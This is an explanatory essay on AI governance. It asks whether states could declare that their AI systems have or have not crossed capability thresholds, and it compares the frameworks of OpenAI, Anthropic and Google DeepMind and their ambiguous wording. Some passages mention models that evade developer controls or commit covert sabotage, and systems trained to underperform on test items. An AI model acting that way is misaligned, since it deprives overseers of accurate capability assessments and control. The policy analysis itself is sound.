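# Declaring whether a state's AI systems have crossed a capability threshold

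## What a threshold declaration is and why it might replace a count

A threshold declaration, or status declaration, is a state's formal statement to other states about whether its most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have reached a named level of ability. The level might be the ability to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, or to do AI research without human help. Threshold status is the finding that a system, or a state's best systems taken together, has or has not reached that level.

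Governments already exchange count declarations, which state how many missiles, tanks or other weapons each has. A threshold declaration would instead state whether a country's AI systems have crossed a set level of capability. Its diplomatic form comes from arms control and its levels from AI companies, several of which grade their own models in tiers and apply stricter precautions to the higher ones. It might replace a count because nobody quite knows what to count in AI.

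### Confidence-building measures and the missile count

Both kinds of declaration are confidence-building measures, which are steps, usually short of a binding limit, that states take to reduce mistrust and misreading of one another. Such measures became popular during the Cold War. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists classic examples, including direct telephone lines for nuclear crises, foreign observers at military exercises, rules for rival navies that meet on the high seas, and the exchange of data on troop movements under the Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe. States use these measures because they have imperfect information about what their rivals can do and intend to do, and may misjudge them.

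Most of these measures are voluntary, so a government can drop one whenever it likes. That is a weakness, but it is also why governments that would refuse a treaty sometimes accept one of these measures. A few have proved more durable than they look. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) point out in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* that the Russian military kept sharing information about missile launches with the United States, through a Cold War data exchange, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

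A count declaration works for missiles because each one is a discrete object that sits in one place at a time. A state cannot quickly copy a missile, and two missiles of a type can do roughly twice the damage of one. So if a government declares 400 missiles this year after declaring 300 last year, its neighbour learns how much the force it faces has grown. The number reveals very little else, so the engineering stays secret. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) makes a similar point about inspections, which let states verify nuclear agreements without showing inspectors much of the valuable research behind their centrifuges, missiles and bombers.

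### Why the count fails for AI

Suppose one country has a single AI model that can break into the control network of a power grid, while its neighbour has a hundred models that can do little beyond drafting letters and summarising documents. A count puts the neighbour ahead by a hundred to one, but the first country is ahead for any purpose a defence ministry cares about. The neighbour's larger number is unlikely to make up the difference, because models that all fail at a task seldom succeed at it together.

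Suppose the country with the single model rents more chips and runs a thousand copies of it at once. Does it have one system or a thousand? A trained model is a file of numbers that costs almost nothing to copy. Running the copies takes chips and electricity, but the number in use can rise and fall within an hour as demand changes, so a declared count would quickly be out of date.

Counting models instead of copies doesn't help much. Developers can fine-tune a single base model (train it further on a smaller, more specialised set of material) for uses that have little in common, as Shoker and colleagues note in their 2024 essay. Someone would have to decide whether each variant is a new system, and the count would depend mostly on the rule they chose.

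Unlike a missile in its silo, an AI system can also become more capable while the count stays the same. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) warn in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that someone could discover a new way of prompting an old model that makes it perform much better on a critical test.

Quantity still matters. A thousand copies of a system that can find flaws in software will find more flaws than one copy will. But a reader can't interpret the number of copies without knowing what one copy can do, so the system's ability has to be established before the copies are counted.

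Most proposals for AI treaties target things that can be counted. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* compares verified accounting of advanced chips with verified accounting of uranium, but finds no nuclear precedent for verifying software. Another popular quantity is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes one by Bilge that would reserve training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for a joint international laboratory, and one by Miotti and Wasil that would draw a similar line at 10<sup>24</sup>. The exception in that review is the proposal by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, who would draw the line at a qualitative "tolerable" level of risk.

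Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* why governments use compute as a stand-in for what an AI system can do. Tying scrutiny to capabilities would be more direct, but governments often learn what those are only after the developer has trained or even released the system, whereas they can know the compute figure beforehand.

Training compute becomes a less accurate stand-in for capability over time, because better algorithms and data rapidly raise the ability of models trained at any given scale. Scher and colleagues concede this in proposing a ban on training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. A state could stay under a fixed limit for years while its systems became far more capable.

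Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds the same tension when asking what conditions should let states relax an agreed limit on AI. Conditions that anyone can check unambiguously tend to be less accurate guides to the real risk. Similarly, a declaration about what a state's AI systems can do is a more accurate guide than a count of its chips, but it is hard to check, whereas a rival has some hope of checking the count. Finke ranks accuracy above ease of checking, on the assumption that the governments involved fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Two governments with milder fears could reasonably prefer the chip count.

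### Developers' levels and the if-then commitment

The levels used in a status declaration would come from safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers set capability thresholds and say what follows when a model reaches one. A capability threshold is a described ability that calls for stronger safeguards or other action once a model has it. Anthropic uses a ladder of AI Safety Levels loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of American laboratories. The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, had four grades from "low" to "critical". Google DeepMind sets what it calls Critical Capability Levels. These frameworks rest on if-then commitments, which a September 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment describes this way: if a model has capability X, then precautions Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are.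 In the primer's example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that in 2025 several developers announced either that new models had set off early warnings or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

A status declaration is an if-then commitment without the "then". State A reports whether its systems have crossed the threshold but promises nothing about what it will do next. This makes the declaration much easier to sign than a limit. It also keeps one of the advantages that the Carnegie Endowment primer attributes to if-then commitments, which is that people need not agree on whether the danger is close. A government that thinks the threshold is decades away can declare "not crossed" every year with little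 difficulty. A government that expects a crossing next spring gets a statement from its rival that would have to change when the crossing came. The drawback is that a declaration of "crossed" does not indicate what the declaring state means to do about it.

### A specimen declaration

An invented text shows the parts that a status declaration needs:

> State A makes this declaration to State B as of 1 January 2027. It covers every AI system that any company, laboratory or public agency under State A's jurisdiction has trained or operates, whether released or not. No covered system has reached Level 3 for chemical and biological weapons, which is the ability to guide a person without specialist training through making and releasing a weapon that could kill thousands.

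The declaration gives a date because developers keep training new systems and improving old ones, so the finding can only be true of a particular day. The second sentence defines the covered systems, which are those the declaration applies to. Its last four words probably matter more than anything else in the text, because a developer may use its strongest system internally for months before releasing it, and may never release it. State A names a domain because its systems could be past a dangerous level in computer intrusion and well short of one in biology. The level and the finding come next. If the finding were the opposite, State A would write that at least one covered system has reached Level 3 and leave the rest unchanged.

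A capability level describes what a system can do, whereas a risk level is a judgement of how much harm is likely once safeguards are counted. If a laboratory in State A kept a system past Level 3 on an isolated machine in a locked room, the risk might be small, but State A would still have to declare a crossing.

By design, State B does not learn from the specimen how many systems State A has, where they run, how their developers built them, what the safeguards are or what State A intends. Shoker and colleagues regard uncertainty about intent as a general problem with AI, because one model can serve so many purposes that possessing it does not predict how a state will use it. A missile count also leaves intent uncertain, but less so, because a missile has fewer peaceful uses.

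A threshold declaration does not entirely avoid counting. When State A declares "not crossed", it is saying that it has zero systems at or above Level 3. Zero is the only count that stays the same under any rule for counting copies and variants, because there are none to count. Once the true figure is above zero, states can again disagree about which rule to use, and a rival would learn little from hearing whether the figure was four or forty.

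### How near governments have come

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 nations and the European Union signed a ministerial statement, and 16 developers signed a parallel set of commitments, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). Belfield recounts that the states agreed to work towards shared thresholds. Developers have since done more than governments by publishing frameworks with levels, though *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds the definitions still largely qualitative. The main intergovernmental texts of late 2026 contain no common list of levels.

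The idea came back in September 2026 in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its signatories are the president of the European Commission and leaders or foreign ministers from twenty countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and Türkiye. (A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, put the number of countries at 21.) The signatories ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

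Before the institution could convene anyone, somebody would have to know that a state's AI systems had crossed a threshold. The signatories don't specify who that would be. It could be the state itself, through something like the specimen declaration, the institution's own testers, or a company that reports the crossing. They don't name any thresholds either. The Call therefore depends on knowing whether a threshold has been crossed but provides no way to establish it, and the institution itself is only a proposal for governments to "explore".

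The Call is also weaker because the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed it when Stanciuc reported on it. Developers in the United States and China do most of the work on the most capable systems, so a declaration regime without those two would consist largely of countries with few such systems to declare.

France, Japan and the United Kingdom did sign the Paris declaration of 9 November 2026. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone as signatories, plus nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The United States and China are again missing, and so is Google. The signatories commit to establishing a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks, and agree to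 publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format.

This sentence is the most useful one governments have yet signed for status declarations, because if State A and State B test in different ways, "not crossed" may not mean the same thing in both. The signatories are more cautious about warnings. They "recognize the value" of sharing timely information on serious incidents and "other material precursor signals of serious harm", between governments as well as between companies, and of exploring whether a mechanism for doing so would help. A model approaching a dangerous level might well count as a precursor signal, but the signatories do not define the term, so a government that preferred to withhold the information could argue that it doesn't.

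During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither side's account mentions levels. In *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs states in three sentences that the two countries will exchange views on risks and benefits, meet next in November, and set up a channel for AI incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports much the same from the White House fact sheet and adds that American officials did not specify what would count as an incident.

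The two governments use different names for the technology. According to the White House, both leaders agreed to speak of "super intelligence", but the Chinese ministry's English text uses "AI" throughout. They still have some way to go before they can agree on the wording of a Level 3. There is also a political limit on the American side. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". That objection probably applies less to a voluntary statement from one government to another than to the institution in the September Call.

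Britain's proposal is the newest. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office and dated 30 November, sets out four guardrails for a "Manchester Compact" that Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. AI should do what people want, and they should be able to step in when it goes wrong; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and the public should have confidence that AI serves good ends. The proposal has no named levels. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and those could conceivably include levels.

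### Proposals for disclosure between states

Researchers have gone further than governments, though they too mostly stop short of a yes-or-no statement. The most detailed scheme is in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research organisation that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. An appendix sketches how the United States and China might move from today's position to a full treaty.

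The path opens with a joint declaration by the two heads of state on responsible AI, and limited declarations of data on chips and research. Next, the two countries make confidential annual disclosures about their "high-consequence" AI systems. Each disclosure covers the purpose and capabilities of every such system, the hardware that runs it, and the location and capacity of the data centres, but leaves out the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its algorithms. Both countries also give advance notice of major training runs and deployments above agreed thresholds. Other nations then begin to disclose voluntarily how many data centres and large models they have above those thresholds. Binding limits, and tests of ways to verify them, come only after these steps.

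The annual disclosure asks for much more than the specimen does. State A would have to tell State B what each of its most important systems can do and where the machines are. Neither government seems likely to agree to that early on, and the sequence is presented as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. A status declaration would fit somewhere before that stage, when a government was not yet willing to describe its systems one by one. The later disclosure by other nations combines the two approaches by counting the models above a threshold, so the objections to counting models apply to it whenever the count is more than zero.

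In a 2024 essay, Shoker and colleagues suggest a different exchange. Signatories of an American-led declaration on military AI would swap the results of model evaluations and of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to bring out harmful behaviour. Without some empirical testing, they argue, governments could bluff about their AI or play it down. Test results also show what a model can do while revealing relatively little about how its developer made it, a trade-off similar to the one that made missile counts acceptable. A status declaration would reduce these results to a single finding, which would protect more secrets but remove the evidence a sceptical reader would want.

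*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, favours agreements in which countries define the AI capabilities that concern them. It also favours early agreements against secret development, since without them a country may have no grounds for trusting that its rival has no hidden project. Hidden projects are the central worry for a status declaration, because the whole statement is false if the declaring government conceals a covered system or doesn't know about one.

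*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) proposes that Chinese developers tell regulators when a model is approaching a dangerous threshold. A defence ministry can count the missiles in its own inventory, but most developers of advanced AI are private, so a government without such an arrangement would have to base its declaration on what companies chose to tell it.

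No state appears to have made a status declaration as of early December 2026. One would expect to find the first in the Seoul statement, the September Call, the Paris declaration, the announcements from Washington and Beijing or the British proposal, but none of these contains a government's finding about its own systems. A confidential declaration between two governments is possible, and outsiders might never hear of it. The closest public example is a remark by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, when he introduced the Manchester Compact. After talking to the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI laboratories, he said that the world could be approaching a moment when AI development involves little or no human contribution. The remark resembles a declaration because a head of government was describing how near a threshold was, on a known date and on expert advice. But Burnham did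 not define the threshold or say which systems he meant, and he was speaking about the field as a whole, not about whether any system in Britain had crossed it.

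## How the levels are worded and where the wording is unclear

A prime minister can describe a threshold loosely, but a government needs a written definition to declare that the threshold has not been crossed. So far, AI developers have written nearly all the candidate definitions, to guide their own decisions. A developer's employees can ask the colleague who drafted the definition what an unclear word means, whereas a rival state has to rely on the text alone.

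### The main levels as they stand

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High when it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. It might do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", meaning ones with some effort put into securing them, or by automating the discovery and use of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

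A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model, equipped with tools, can find zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't know about) and write working exploits for them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The exploits must be "of all severity levels". The second is that the model can invent new strategies for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

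OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed a model called Astra at Critical and restated the two conditions almost word for word. The only notable change is that the first condition no longer includes "tool-augmented".

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A system reaches CB-1 when it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" and use them. It reaches CB-2 when it can stand in for the experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons.

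Footnotes make CB-2 much more specific. The team using the system has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and the experts it would otherwise have to recruit number in the hundreds worldwide. The weapon could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. The baseline for comparison is a world whose best AI models date from 2023.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research can also be reached in two ways. Models reach it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. They also reach it if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, in a way that seems likely to cause further acceleration. The new pace must be double both the pace Anthropic would have expected and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without much help from AI.

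Doubling means more here than it may appear to. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which developers use 3 times as much computing power and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, which multiply to a ninefold gain. Doubling the speed puts two such years into one, so the gain is 9 × 9 = 81, not 18. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the Critical level for self-improvement, which a model can reach by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, for several months running. In Anthropic's units that is five years in one, or 9<sup>5</sup>, a gain of about 59,000. A country whose AI research had tripled in speed could be past Anthropic's threshold and nowhere near this part of OpenAI's. (OpenAI's level has a second route, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which that country might or might not have.)

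Google DeepMind's levels are the hardest to apply from the text alone. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes version 3.0 of the company's framework. A Critical Capability Level is one at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". The first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons covers a model that gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", resulting in additional expected harm "at severe scale". Uplift is the extra help a person gets from the model. Anyone applying the level needs to know which scenarios Google DeepMind uses and how much harm counts as severe.

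The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. Its red lines mark intolerable outcomes, and its yellow lines give early warning of them. Under the framework, a system that has crossed neither line is fit for routine use. A system that has crossed a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and if it crosses a red line, its development or deployment should stop. Assessors consider where the system runs and who might misuse it as well as what it can do, so "past the red line" partly describes risk, whereas OpenAI's "Critical" describes capability.

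### The AI Safety Levels and what replaced them

The "Level 3" in the specimen declaration resembles a level on Anthropic's old scale. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how the scale worked when Anthropic introduced it in September 2023. In an if-then commitment, Anthropic attached safeguards to each level of capability and promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place before reaching the next level. At first the term "AI Safety Level" applied to models as well as safeguards, so a label such as ASL-2 described both what a model could do and how its developer protected it. A government could have used the label unchanged in a declaration such as "our best system is at ASL-2".

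In October 2024, Anthropic limited the label to safeguards and gave capabilities their own thresholds. In March 2025, it dropped its promise to define tests for the next level by the time it built models at the current one, saying that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This is a reason for a declaration to name a domain, as the specimen does, rather than assign a whole system a single level.

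Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic now uses the safety levels only for the protections on its current models. For more capable models, it considers a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" and would rather developers make a strong argument that the risk is low. It also separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends to the whole industry. It won't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally, although it expects to keep meeting them at two of the four thresholds. The capability thresholds now appear in the first column of a table of recommendations. A status declaration needs only that column, but Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

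The wording of the thresholds changed three more times by July, as the policy's changelog and Anthropic's page of updates record:

- On 2 April, version 3.1 clarified the research threshold. The old text was about compressing two years of AI progress into one, and readers had pointed out that this could mean doubling overall progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose overall progress.
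- On 26 May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, to fit the danger Anthropic had in mind more closely.
- On 8 July, version 3.4 revised the research threshold again, for the case where progress is steady or slowing but would be much slower without AI. Anthropic decided that this is not a crossing.

(Version 3.2, in late April, dealt with outside review and left the thresholds alone.)

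These differences can change whether a laboratory has crossed the threshold. Suppose that in March 2026 a laboratory's AI tools had doubled its researchers' productivity, but overall progress had risen by only 30 per cent because chips and experiments also limit the pace. The laboratory would have crossed the threshold on one reading of version 3.0 but not on the other. Suppose instead that a chip shortage would have halved the speed of progress, but AI tools made up the loss. The tools account for half of all progress, yet the laboratory has not crossed the threshold under version 3.4, because the shortage may keep offsetting their effect. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

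Anthropic has dropped some subjects from its list of thresholds. The 2025 version that METR quotes had a threshold for helping people with basic training to make CBRN weapons of any kind. The July 2026 version covers only chemical and biological weapons, so a system that could help a graduate build a radiological device would not cross a threshold on that basis. A declaration that borrowed Anthropic's thresholds would therefore have to give the version number as well as the date. Anthropic logs its changes, which makes it easier for outsiders to tell whether a change clarifies a threshold or weakens it.

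### Two honest readers of one definition

In a hypothetical test, an AI system tries to break into forty widely used products. It finds unknown flaws and writes working exploits for six of them: two web browsers, three operating systems, and a water pump controller that has had no security update since 2009. A person picks each target, starts each run, and twice restarts a frozen machine. Has the system met the first condition for Critical?

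One reviewer says the level has been reached. The reviewer counts six as "many" because a good human team might be proud of one or two in a year, and counts the products as "critical systems" because billions of people depend on browsers and operating systems. The reviewer compares starting a run to switching on a dishwasher, and doesn't count either that or restarting a frozen machine as an intervention.

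Her colleague says no. His count is zero, rather than five or four, because no product on the list is both hardened and critical. He takes "critical systems" to mean power grids, hospitals and the like, which excludes the browsers and operating systems, although they are hardened. The pump controller is critical, but nobody has hardened it. Even if he conceded all six, he would ask why six out of forty counts as "many", and he thinks that choosing a promising target is a large part of a hacker's skill.

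Both positions are reasonable, because the text gives no number for "many" and no total to compare it with. The phrase "of all severity levels" is even odder. It presumably means that the exploits should range up to the most serious, but taken literally, it would place a system that found catastrophic flaws and no trivial ones below the threshold.

When OpenAI announced Astra's status, it paraphrased the condition more loosely than the formal text, saying that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". A model that a person guided at every third step would fit that description, but such guidance would surely count as "human intervention". OpenAI also dropped the word "critical". The company may well be right about Astra, but a government that used the paraphrase would be declaring something different from one that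 used the formal text.

Anthropic's "significantly help" has a similar problem. Suppose four of twenty graduates succeed at a harmless stand-in for a weapons task with the model's help, while only one of another twenty succeeds without it. One reader sees a fourfold increase, which is significant in the everyday sense. A statistician finds that the result isn't statistically significant, because a gap at least this large in the model's favour would turn up by chance about one time in six if the model made no difference.

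The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the same kind of complaint about the High level for cybersecurity. It calls the level vague and raises the possibility that AI will enormously boost human attackers before it automates anything. The complaint about vagueness is fair, but the framework lists automation after the word "including", so a model that removed bottlenecks in some other way could arguably still qualify.

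### Choices that a definition has to settle

A test with safeguards on measures the product that ordinary customers get, which may refuse dangerous requests, while a test with them off measures what the developer has, or what a thief would have after stealing the model and removing the refusals. A rival state should care more about the test without safeguards, because a government can order them removed from a system on its own territory. Google DeepMind's phrase "absent mitigation measures" means that its levels describe systems without safeguards.

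Even so, some thresholds depend on how people use a system. Anthropic's remaining threshold covers AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that can act independently and covertly enough to plausibly commit disastrous sabotage. A laboratory could move a model across this threshold by connecting it to the laboratory's most important computers, and back again by disconnecting it. The threshold is sensible for a company to monitor, but it fits badly in a statement about what a country's systems can do.

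Losing the word "tool-augmented" matters because a language model without tools only produces text. If it can also run code, read the error message and try again, it has a much better chance of producing a working exploit. So if State A tests its system without tools and State B tests an identical one with them, State B will probably report a crossing first. OpenAI's Critical level for biology includes a model that testers "can" connect to laboratory equipment, whether or not anyone has.

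Developers also use different baselines to measure how much a model helps. OpenAI's High level for biology uses the tools of 2021, Anthropic's CB-2 uses the AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind's level uses a world without generative AI. Microsoft's lowest tier, as METR quotes it, refers to information "already publicly available", which grows every year. Meta asks how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If State B published an equally capable model for anyone to download, State A's model would no longer be unique, and State A might go from "crossed" to "not crossed" without changing its own system. A fixed year prevents this, but testers will find it increasingly hard to recruit people who can work as everyone did in 2021.

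The companies also describe the person the model helps in different ways. OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Microsoft calls much the same person a "medium-skilled actor". Both companies rate a model "High" if it gives this person meaningful help with a known biological weapon, but they define "Critical" differently. Microsoft's "Critical" includes a model that significantly lowers the barriers for low-skilled people to make a known weapon. OpenAI reserves the level for models that help experts make dangerous new weapons or that can do the whole job themselves. Google DeepMind's level sorts people by resources instead of skill, so it would rank a rich amateur above a poor expert.

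The amount of harm the levels refer to also varies, sometimes within one company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company complies with California's and the European Union's rules. It reuses the wording of High and Critical for cybersecurity and biology, under the names Tier 2 and Tier 3, but the risks it covers begin at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

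### One system under three frameworks

In an invented example, a developer tests its system, K, with safeguards off. One in twenty biology graduates could make and release a certain known toxin using only the tools of 2021, but five in twenty could with K's help. A release would probably kill about 200 people. K does not help with designing anything new.

| Framework | Level | Finding for K | What decides it |
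|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | High, biological and chemical | Crossed | A graduate counts as a novice, the toxin is a known threat, and the threshold has no minimum death toll |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | CB-1 | Not crossed | 200 deaths fall short of "catastrophic damages" |
| Google DeepMind, as quoted by METR, version 3.0 | CBRN uplift level 1 | Undetermined | The answer depends on the reference scenarios and on "severe scale" |

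The Anthropic result is fairly hard to dispute, because Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" for harms on the order of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. The OpenAI result is easier to dispute, because a reader who checked that framework's definition of severe harm could object that the level is about weapons that kill thousands, and mark K "not crossed". The same reader would mark K "crossed" under the same sentence in OpenAI's newer document, where the figure is 50 deaths.

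Suppose State A and State B each own a copy of K. State A uses Anthropic's text and declares "not crossed", while State B uses OpenAI's and declares "crossed". Both declarations are true, but a third government reading them would conclude that State B was ahead in a dangerous technology.

The mismatch is worse in cybersecurity because version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for it. A state that adopted Anthropic's list would have no cybersecurity crossing to declare, even though OpenAI has announced one.

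### How far developers have put numbers on their thresholds

Numbers would remove some of this doubt, but developers have supplied few. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives each company a percentage on each criterion, with the supporting passages and the reasoning. Vague commitments earn partial credit. On having an executive in charge of risk, for instance, three companies got 25% for mentioning something like such a post, and Anthropic got 75% for describing one in detail.

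Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%. In risk analysis and evaluation, the part that includes thresholds, it would get 39%, its lowest score among the four parts, so a government that copied the best existing practice would still fall well short of the criteria.

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, which is the most risk it will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. One example is a one-in-ten-thousand chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people. The researchers found that thresholds often depend instead on words such as "severe" and "acceptable", with no measurable condition.

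This is good evidence that the frameworks are vague, but it bears only indirectly on status declarations, because a company can describe a capability precisely without disclosing how much risk it accepts. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good, and they acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgement. Their study predates Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's governance framework.

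The vagueness is sometimes deliberate. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as providing "important flexibility" while the science is young. METR found that xAI and Magic, unlike most of the twelve companies, rely heavily on benchmark scores. It is easy to agree on a score, but scores can quickly stop being useful for distinguishing between systems. Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits, and OpenAI, worried that the model had seen the material in training, had to build a new test.

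Regulation has not forced developers to clarify their wording. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires them to define "measurable" tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't yet reached. OpenAI's governance framework describes its cybersecurity tiers as "measurable thresholds", but Tier 3 repeats the text of the old Critical level, including the words "many" and "hardened". The code also calls for "state of the art" methods of modelling risk without defining them, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that experts do not agree on what those methods are.

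### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and for the first time treated one of its models as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, soon accused it of breaking the law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against misalignment that its own framework demanded for a model at High. (A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend.)

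OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that combined High cybersecurity capability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy. The company conceded that its wording was ambiguous, promised to clarify it, and said it was confident it had complied with the law.

OpenAI and the Midas Project disagree about whether a condition in the danger column of OpenAI's table also applies to the safeguards column. In the danger column for High cybersecurity, OpenAI warns that models able to evade its controls could undermine all its other protections, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". In the safeguards column, it requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" without that condition. OpenAI in effect applied the condition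 to the safeguards too, while the Midas Project read the safeguards column as written.

The Midas Project's reading seems closer to the text. A drafter who wanted the condition in the safeguards column could easily have repeated it there. A separate table also calls for a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model is High or Critical in any tracked area. But that entry is in the long-range autonomy row, under the heading "Potential response", so OpenAI could say it too applies only to autonomous models. OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the safeguards, since a model that can't act for long by itself is less likely to evade its controls.

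The two sides could agree on the model's cybersecurity level and still disagree about what followed from it. A status declaration doesn't commit a state to any action when a level is reached, so two states would avoid that dispute. But OpenAI's defence also depended on long-range autonomy, a capability for which it had set no threshold. The framework lists this capability among the areas where OpenAI is still working out what to measure, and a reader couldn't determine from the text whether GPT-5.3-Codex had it. Two governments could easily get into the same position if a level in their declaration depended on a second, undefined level.

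Stelling and colleagues point out that SB 53 also leaves open what counts as a violation. California's courts could eventually decide that, but two states making a voluntary declaration would have no one to decide it unless they appointed someone.

### What two states would have to agree on

The obvious remedy is a common text. For the first Critical condition it might run like this:

> With all safeguards off and the tools in Annex 1, the system produces working exploits for previously unknown flaws in at least ten of the forty products in Annex 2, within seven days for each product. No person gives it any input after the start except to restart failed equipment.

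The two reviewers would now agree that six out of forty is "not crossed", but they would have to say the same of nine, a score that would alarm any defence ministry. The products would also change as their makers patched them, and a developer that wanted a low score could train its system to do badly on those forty while leaving it formidable everywhere else. Keeping the list secret until the day of the test would help, but someone both governments trusted would have to hold it. The tradeoff Finke found between accuracy and ease of checking applies here too.

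The states would need a procedure for revising the text. Anthropic made three changes in under five months in 2026, a pace that would be too fast for most foreign ministries. A fixed annual revision might work if each declaration named the edition it used and neither side could change a definition alone. The states would also need to decide which language version governs. Washington and Beijing can't yet agree on whether to call the subject "AI" or "super intelligence", so their translators are unlikely to agree on the exact meaning of "hardened".

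Anthropic recommends that countries harmonise their rules, including "standards of evidence", to avoid a race to the bottom. That may be more than two rivals can manage at the start. It would be easier for each state to declare its status under both its own text and the other's. Both states would then report K as "not crossed" under Anthropic's wording and "crossed" under OpenAI's, and nobody would take the different definitions as evidence that the systems' capabilities differ.

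Before signing, the two governments could also test the wording on invented cases. Officials on each side would receive the same thirty descriptions like that of K, some deliberately hard to classify, and mark each "crossed" or "not crossed" without consulting the other side. If they disagreed on ten of the thirty, the definition wouldn't be ready, and the negotiators would know which words to work on. The exercise wouldn't require access to real models or reveal any secrets.

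## How test results become a finding of crossed or not crossed

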